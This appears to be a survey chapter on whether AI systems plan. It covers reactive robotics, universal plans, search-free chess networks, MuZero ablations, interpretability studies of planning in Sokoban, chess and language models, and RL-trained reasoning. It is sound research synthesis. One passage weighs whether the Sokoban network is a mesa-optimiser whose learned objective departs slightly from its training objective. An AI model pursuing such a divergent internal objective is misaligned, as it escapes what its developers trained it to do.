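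Suppose a network has 100 layers and needs two for each sequential step of a plan. It can compute up to 50 steps before it produces a token. Using activations from earlier tokens doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can draw only on lower layers. The network can get past the limit by feeding its output back in. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of intermediate results, it can use up to 100,000 layers in succession.

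The mathematical results support only the conclusion that a transformer can't carry out unlimited search in a single pass. This is narrower than what Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from the fixed time per token. A transformer could still carry out a short search in one pass, and a large enough network can handle any problem of a fixed size. A network can also examine several branches in parallel, or replace the later part of a search with a learned estimate, as AlphaZero does.

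These results concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, so they don't show that training will find that setting. They do narrow down where learned planning could take place. In a standard transformer, a few steps of latent planning could happen within one pass. A long search would have to use the tokens the model writes, or notes and other changes it makes to its surroundings and later reads back. A recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from one step to the next, could continue a long search without writing anything down.

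## The case that skilled action needs little planning

A tradition that took shape in the mid-1980s holds that a capable machine need not search through possible futures at all, contrary to what is assumed both by people who want to build a planner and by people who expect training to produce one. According to David Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), AI researchers had taken it for granted that activity comes from making and executing plans until 1985, when several of them, including Chapman, independently concluded that most activity needs no plans.

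### Acting without a map or a plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that had no central model of their surroundings. He stacked simple behaviours in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand was holding something. Herbert reached, grasped and withdrew in the right order, though nothing inside it represented that order. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again has less need to remember or predict.

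Philip Agre and Chapman, also at MIT, wrote Pengi (1987), a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees chasing it. Pengi has no map of the maze. It tracks a few things by their current role, such as the block it is about to kick, and a fixed circuit uses this information to choose the next move. A single rule about "the bee that is chasing me" therefore covers every bee in every maze. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) made a similar point about people, complaining that theories of action treated everyday activity as running program-like plans and improvisation as marginal.

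The anthropologist Lucy Suchman still gave plans a role in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), but a smaller one. Her example is a canoeist who studies some rapids from above and works out a route between the rocks, but who steers by skill once in the water and may abandon the route. The plan still helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. Suchman called plans resources for action. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) draws a related contrast between a plan as a program, which an agent executes, and a plan as a communication, which an agent interprets much as a person follows spoken directions. Chapman adds that a plan for an intelligent reader can be short, since it only has to cover the points where the right action isn't obvious.

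The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an expert changes gear without thinking. The brothers argued that experts normally don't solve problems or make decisions, and that when experts do deliberate, they are mostly checking an intuition. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is weak evidence, though, and in later experiments strong players chose worse moves when distracted.

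These are good examples of skilled action without much planning, but in most of them the agent can find out what it needs to know by looking. The commuter often can't. If she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, she has to connect that fact about a place she can't see with a turn she will make in ten minutes. A driver who reacted only to what was in view would drive to the river before changing route.

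### Universal plans and the counting argument

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed the "universal plan", which stores a reaction for every situation the agent could meet. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over. A robot with an ordinary plan would have to stop and plan again each time, but one with a universal plan would look up what to do with the blocks in their new positions.

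Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such a plan would almost always be too big to store. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and any combination of readings can occur. It can then meet 2^n situations. If the plan only has to settle whether to act in each one, there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. The robot must hold its plan in a circuit of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and any input can come from any gate or sensor, so the number of circuits with g gates is at most

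16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

where a is the number of outputs, here one. With ten sensors there are 2^1,024 plans, but 60 gates can form at most about 2^982 circuits. Fewer than one plan in a trillion would fit. The table shows roughly how many gates it takes before there are as many circuits as plans.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
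| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion |

A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 dots would need 10,000 such sensors. Ginsberg also described stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A single stack of nine blocks can be in 9!, or 362,880, different orders, and there are many more arrangements with several stacks. He argued that stored reactions would be no better in chess, since moving one piece by one square can change the best move. A person dealing with the baby might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it was. He concluded that an agent has to look and then think before it acts.

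He conceded that stored reactions could be enough for something like a video game, where speed matters more than getting every move right. He also conceded that his argument seemed to rule out machine planning as well, since a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people evidently do manage to work out what to do, so a machine might too.

Schoppers (1989) replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* that a universal plan stores one reaction for each class of situations. This takes more memory but makes the average response faster, and he thought the added speed justified the extra memory.

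### Penguins and fruitcake

Chapman replied that most of the plans Ginsberg counted are arbitrary, with no pattern in which situation goes with which action, whereas real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's counting argument would also show that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Chapman also pointed out that Pengi keeps some information from one moment to the next, so it doesn't have to get everything from its sensors at once.

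To make the point he wrote Blockhead, which solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of blocks it is shown. It has a visual system with five movable markers and a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit receives information only about the marked spots. Blockhead works like this:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further. This is the bottom of the stack to copy.
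2. It finds another block with the same label and marks it.
3. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile that contains this block. If the top block isn't the one it needs, it puts the top block on the table and repeats the step.
4. It puts the block it needs on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one, and starts again from step 2. It stops when the first marker is over empty space.

Forty-five blocks can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. It can do this with 152 gates because it ignores nearly all the differences between arrangements. For example, it digs out a block the same way whichever blocks are on top.

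With Blockhead, Chapman answered Ginsberg's claim about fruitcake, but the program is weaker evidence against planning in general, because he worked out the routine himself and wrote it into the circuit. Someone still had to see that the routine would work, and the planner in Geffner's tower puzzle found a comparable one by search. Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi knew only one game, didn't improve with practice, and couldn't handle some kinds of new situation. He accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans, but thought AI needed new ideas about what plans are.

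*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) later proved a limit on what structure can achieve. No rule that chooses one action at a time can be both small and fast and still reach the goal in every solvable planning problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. "Small" and "fast" mean that memory and running time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The task is easy if either requirement is dropped. An exponentially large table can store every answer for quick lookup, or a small program can run a complete planner at every step, perform the first action and discard the rest of the plan. An outside observer could distinguish the program from the table only by how long it took.

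The theorem also covers a neural network that runs once per action, provided the network grows only polynomially with the problem. But it concerns the worst cases, which planners can solve only slowly. Jonsson and Backstrom also report an earlier result by Bart Selman, who showed, under a similar conjecture, that a small and fast rule can't always find the shortest solution even for stacking blocks. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because it doesn't look for the shortest solution. How much an agent can do with stored reactions therefore depends on how regular the task is and how often it requires the best answer.

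### Chess in a single glance

Chess is a good test because Ginsberg thought it especially unsuitable for stored reactions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play it without examining any later position. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 search each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single computer 8,864 days. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest predicted estimate.

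The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memory alone, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in training. AlphaZero, with 400 rounds of search per move, solved 95.6%.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. The gap may be partly because people and programs rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings aren't comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. A strong player who looked through the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs probably punish more reliably than people do. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training data was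 rated 412 points above the network, which corresponds to scoring about 91% of the available points in games between them.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it might start one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose. The network has no record of its previous moves, so it can't keep to a plan it has begun, as a person could by remembering which checkmate she had started. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them looked at least 99% certain to win, so the ratings include some help from a program that searches.

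Networks have improved since. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The network is strong without search, but its developers also put it back into the full searching program, which then won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, because the network then has to play the move it ranks highest, with no search to correct a bad first guess. It proposes training the network further on the results of games it plays without searching.

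The best programs still search, and search helps most when the network is weak. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 rounds of search raised Leela's rating from 2418 to 2858. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a network of only 6.3 million parameters, whose rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The two studies used different rating scales and very different amounts of search, so they don't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as networks grow. Ginsberg suggested calling behaviour cognitive if the agent can do it better with more mental effort. The programs' play fits this definition when they search, but not when the network answers in one pass, because it then can't use extra time.

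### Taking the planner out of MuZero

In these chess experiments, the network learned from a search that had already taken place. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much search contributes during learning and how much it contributes when the system chooses an action. The study used MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks of controlling a simulated body.

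MuZero uses search to produce the targets from which its policy learns, to choose actions during training (which determines what experience the agent gets), and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers switched these three uses on and off. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Search sets learning targets | Search acts in training | Search acts in the test | Median score |
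|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

An agent that had trained with search could therefore act without it and lose only about a tenth of its score. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed arm upright, where searching during the test made a large difference. Even in training, searching two steps ahead worked about as well as searching to unlimited depth in most tasks. Raising the search to 625 simulations per action in the test lowered the median score by 4.7 points from the usual setting, possibly because errors in the learned world model built up.

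The version in the first row still plans a little, because it uses the model to look one step ahead. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many popular test tasks, perhaps even Sokoban, don't require much sophisticated reasoning. If so, the small benefit of searching at the end may be due to the choice of tasks.

### Can intuition replace deliberation?

In *What is the place of planning?*, MacIver, Daw and colleagues (2022) asked whether any problems fundamentally require planning and are ones that model-free learning can't solve. The modern form of the Dreyfus view is that there may be very few. A large enough network, trained on enough examples, might do by intuition what people can only do by deliberation. A human engineer sketches a rocket, finds a fault and revises the sketch, perhaps hundreds of times. A network might produce a sound design in one pass, the way a chess network produces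 a sound move.

In practice the engineers would probably build a prototype, find that their specification had left something out, and query the network again. The process would still involve trial and revision, carried out by people. The thesis is also harder to believe for tasks like running a building site, where unexpected things keep happening and each response has to serve the same long-term goal.

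The chess results support the thesis less than they first seem to. The network doesn't plan when it chooses a move, at least in the sense used here, unless its layers carry out some look-ahead of their own. But it learned from examples that Stockfish produced by searching for the equivalent of 24 years. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify a reaction to every situation from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. The chess network is closer to a cache, although it extends the stored results to positions that Stockfish never examined. Similarly, a language model that learns from human writing may learn the results of planning that people did.

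Training doesn't always require search either. In 2019 OpenAI Five, which has no search procedure, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game whose matches last around 45 minutes. It learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Experience on that scale can apparently replace search in a game. Nobody can run a company or respond to an epidemic that many times, so for such tasks a machine would need a good simulator or a lot of knowledge learned elsewhere. MacIver and colleagues note that deep learning researchers mostly think of planning as a way to manage with less experience. That may be the main reason to plan in tasks that can't be repeated.

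### When the problem is new

Chess960 uses the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row, so memorised openings are of little use. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on it, the network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing positions that can arise only when a pawn is promoted (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). Its move was among Stockfish's top ten 94% of the time in ordinary positions, 89% from shuffled starting positions, and only 14% on boards with up to 15 white knights and several rooks, though 90% of its moves on those boards were still legal.

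The network's knowledge of the rules evidently carried over to very strange boards, but its ability to pick good moves carried over less well. The 14% figure may exaggerate the failure, since with 15 knights many moves outside the top ten would probably also win. In whole games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search, though the gap was smaller against people. Programs that search have an advantage here because their world model, the rules of chess, is exactly right for the new positions.

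Most tasks don't come with exact rules, and search may help much less without them. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores slightly up to about 125 simulations per action, but scores fell sharply with more. With a perfect simulator of the maze, search helped more, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on such mazes. The search depended on learned judgements about which moves to consider and how good the results were, and those judgements were also poor in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues remark that if the judgements had carried over well, it isn't clear that the agent would have needed a model.

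This is a problem for both sides. Anyone who expects intuition to be enough for an AGI must explain how it will work outside the training data, and anyone who wants to add a planner must explain the same about the judgements that guide the planner. Chapman's point about structure gives some reason for optimism, because a task can be new in most of its details but familiar in the ones that matter, as new board games were to the people who played them by rules of thumb. Ginsberg accepted in 1989 that an agent could prepare for every reasonably likely contingency, but he thought that for the unlikely ones it would have to plan again or work within whatever limits its designers had built in.

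## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

A chess network that chooses a move in one pass might look ahead within its layers, or it might only recognise good moves. We can't tell which from its games alone or from the theorem on world models. Researchers have therefore begun to examine networks' activations. They look for something that resembles a plan, alter it, and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

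### What would count as a plan

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict something from what is going on inside a network. Suppose a language model is about to write a sentence ending in "Austin", and a probe can predict "Austin" from activations several words earlier. It is tempting to conclude that the model planned the sentence. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough. They say that a language model plans latently only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

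- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a lead-in that makes the word fit.

Predicting a model's later outputs with a probe is only weak evidence that the model planned them. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, so this could be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

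Probes can also detect information that the network never uses. Dong and colleagues (2025) had treated successful probing as evidence that language models plan their responses. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In the best cases, probes predicted which of four common animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.) The researchers then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

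A model that plans both forward and backward may still do less than a planner in the usual sense, because it can choose an ending and fit other words to it without comparing that ending with any other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one, which means comparing several plans and selecting the best.

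### A network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, with no search procedure. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, though nobody had yet found a plan inside the network.

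In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network that plays a box-pushing game. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so they could probe it one square at a time. One probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off a square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, both probes had F1 scores above 0.8, while probes given only the board scored 0.25 at best. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network in 2024 and could predict the direction of box pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

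To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. The network normally took the short one. They edited its activations by adding the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to squares along the short route, and a pattern for a first step along the long route. When they edited the third layer, the player took the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. Edits to the first layer were less effective for boxes, which went the long way in 56.2% of trials.

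These levels were easy and made for the purpose. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a push as intended only 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This makes the edits less reliable for controlling the network, but a network that keeps updating its plan would be expected to behave this way.

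Extra time improved the plan. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait five moves before acting, the routes that the probes found matched its later behaviour more and more closely. A stored list of responses wouldn't improve through waiting. In the 2024 study, six waiting moves raised the success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels that needed long solutions. Without this extra time, the network tended to place the first box about four moves too early on levels where placing it could block the rest. The network had also learned to delay on its own, sometimes walking in circles before a push. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times.

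*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network forms its plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold routes. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of route channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

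A route develops roughly as follows:

1. The image of the board activates squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend these beginnings a square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.
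4. If two routes lead away from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this account by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The network could then solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search, because the researchers found no stored value for each plan. The 2025 study found that the strength of a route partly serves as such a value, since it determines which of two competing routes survives. The network plans in the sense used here, because it forms possible routes, drops those that run into walls and chooses among the rest before it moves. This process has little resemblance to AlphaZero's tree search.

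Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. That claim is more debatable because it requires the network to have an internal objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The network favours short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner. One could call this a learned objective that differs slightly from the training objective, or a side effect of the procedure.

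The network's design also suits the puzzle unusually well, because the network has a patch of memory for every square and a push affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network that plays Sokoban, and in a network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

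### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) examines a more common kind of network, the transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search turned off. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

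Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In these positions, the right first move depends on the move the player will make after the opponent replies. Altering the activations on the square where that later move would land made the network much less likely to choose the right first move, while altering those on most other squares had far less effect. A probe could also predict the later move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and reported that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and sometimes evaluates more than one line of play.

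This is causal evidence that a network can look ahead within one pass. It doesn't show how often the network does so, because the researchers picked sharp positions where looking ahead was necessary. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, had been trained to predict the results of search.

### Rhymes and articles

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning in language models, because a writer can either choose the rhyme first and build the line towards it, or start writing and look for a rhyme at the end. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They broke its activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to a single concept. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), features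 for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, six tokens before the rhyme. The model normally ended the second line with "a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

The model changed both its last word and the words leading up to it, which Hanna and Ameisen accept as causal evidence of forward and backward planning. The model also represented two candidate rhymes at once, which suggests that it chose between alternatives but doesn't show how.

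Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an accountant", but it can pick "an" over "a" only if it already has the next word in some form. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and the middle sizes fell in between.

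The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote "a" or "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to choose it. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed to choose "an", it became much more likely to do so. The edits had almost no effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

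The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" partly through intermediate steps, such as features that promote the right article, and not only through a direct association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but a similar explanation is less plausible for another of their tests, in which the model must write "there is 1 dog" and not "there are". Small models could do the subtraction in that test but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

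This is backward planning, but only one word ahead. The Qwen models did much less of it in couplets, where they would have to plan further ahead. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its features for the first line's rhyme with those from another couplet, it ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from lines written with and without this change and had the altered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about as often from either kind of line, so it had apparently not chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme.

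Some features do seem to plan a short phrase. For example, boosting a feature for "night" while a model continued a simple story could make it write "in the night". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the intended word, made sense and had a lead-in that suited that word.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which is a good rhyme. They looked for any feature that promoted a later word and that, when suppressed, removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. They found none. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

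The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never specified what to sort by. Nainani and colleagues found that the model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even between successive tokens.

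If a model chooses its rhyme early, it must store the choice somewhere. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for it at the line break in models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the biggest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme there. When Ma and Rui swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other models showed almost no effect. Those models evidently kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line, so they did not need to store a choice at the line break.

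Judged by probes alone, all three large models would have seemed to have a plan at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed the test that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma passed. The 63% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so they showed forward planning in Gemma but didn't test whether it prepared the rest of the line.

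### How much a model works out before it writes

Language models usually write a chain of thought for problems that take many steps, but they might in principle have the whole solution ready before they start. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks.

In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They went through the sequence in writing, one digit at a time. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51% for both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, that probability was 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so the models could have worked out the answer earlier if they had been able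 to count internally.

On common-sense questions, by contrast, the probes could often read an answer near the start of the chain of thought, but it was less accurate than the model's answer without one. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a vague impression rather than the result of a plan, which would make it closer to intuition. They also used probes to predict the next eight tokens of the reasoning. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the first two positions, and accuracy generally declined after that.

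Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that models solve hard problems silently and then write out the steps for show. It is weaker against planning in general, because someone can plan how to solve a problem without knowing the answer. Someone starting a long division has a plan, but a probe for the final answer would find nothing until she had nearly finished.

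The researchers partly addressed this by using probes to predict how long the reasoning would be. The probes did well on the counting task, but there the length of the reasoning follows from the length of the input. They did poorly on a task of tracing a path through a set of links, where the length isn't obvious from the input. This suggests the model hadn't planned its steps in advance, though a probe can also fail because the information is present in a form it can't read.

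How far ahead a model plans probably depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's activations before it writes share with its later activations. The activations carried information about more distant tokens when the task required it, as path-finding can, and mostly about the next token when local grammar was enough. They also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. This is consistent with the model keeping alternatives open, but the method measures association, not cause, and the researchers don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

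### From small open models to the leading systems

Most of these language models are far smaller than today's leading systems. Researchers study them because anyone can download and alter them, and because the tools that extract features are expensive to train for larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small, fast model of its generation, is the only commercial system in the group.

A small model's failure to plan is weak evidence about a large one. In the Qwen family, both forward and backward planning improved with size, and Hanna and Ameisen expect larger models to plan more reliably. But their trend only covers models up to 14 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui's comparison of Gemma with Llama suggests that size alone is not a safe basis for extending it.

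How a network is trained may matter as much for whether it learns to plan. If a language model learning from existing text wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained on its own output would face more pressure to plan. The Sokoban network learned this way, from its own moves, and a badly placed box stayed where it was. Reasoning models also train on text they write, which could encourage latent planning. This training could also discourage such planning, because a model that can write down its plan has less need to keep it in its activations.

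The Sokoban network plans further ahead than the language models, probably in part because a transformer can compute only a limited amount in one pass. The Sokoban network can keep improving a plan from one move to the next without writing anything down.

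## Whether written reasoning is planning

A transformer can do more computation than one pass allows by writing intermediate text and reading it back. Reasoning models write a lot of this text, and much of it reads like a person thinking through a problem. If the models work out their answers through this text, as they appear to, then they deliberate and plan, even though nobody designed a planner for them.

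### How training produces the text

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model reads a question, writes a reasoning trace, and then writes an answer. In the simplest case, the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't.

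The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models with a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and attempt i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where r_i is its reward. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the right attempts, including the reasoning, and pushes down every token in the wrong ones. If the right attempts more often contain a check that caught a mistake, the model will check more often in future.

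A model can learn to reason without anyone grading its reasoning. As Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model only for correct answers and the required format. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model's reasoning habits arose from this training rather than being programmed. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that four such habits explain why written reasoning helps: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

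All four appear in this invented trace. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table. The model may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. It has to end with A on B and B on C.

> I need A on B and B on C. A goes on last, so B has to be on C first. B and C are both free, so I'll put B on C. Now A has to go on B, but A is at the bottom of the pile. That won't work, so I'll go back and free A first. I'll move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Now I'll check the result. B is on C and A is on B, after three moves.

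Taken at face value, this is planning as defined here. The text predicts where one sequence of moves would lead, rules that sequence out and arrives at another before any block has moved.

The origin of these habits is less clear. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes two hypotheses. The first is that the model learns to search during reinforcement learning. The second is that this training only amplifies abilities the model already had from reading human text, which contains many worked solutions and false starts. Under both hypotheses, engineers wrote the checker but not a search procedure. In a later paper, Kambhampati and his colleagues describe this kind of training as running the propose-and-test loop of their LLM-Modulo design during training instead of during use.

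### From failure to rivalling the planners

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They followed it in 2023 with PlanBench, a set of formally specified planning problems whose solutions a program can check. The block problems are small, with at most five blocks, and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, the actions and objects have misleading names. Language models did badly on the ordinary problems and far worse on the renamed ones. When the group tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, they still didn't find it reliable.

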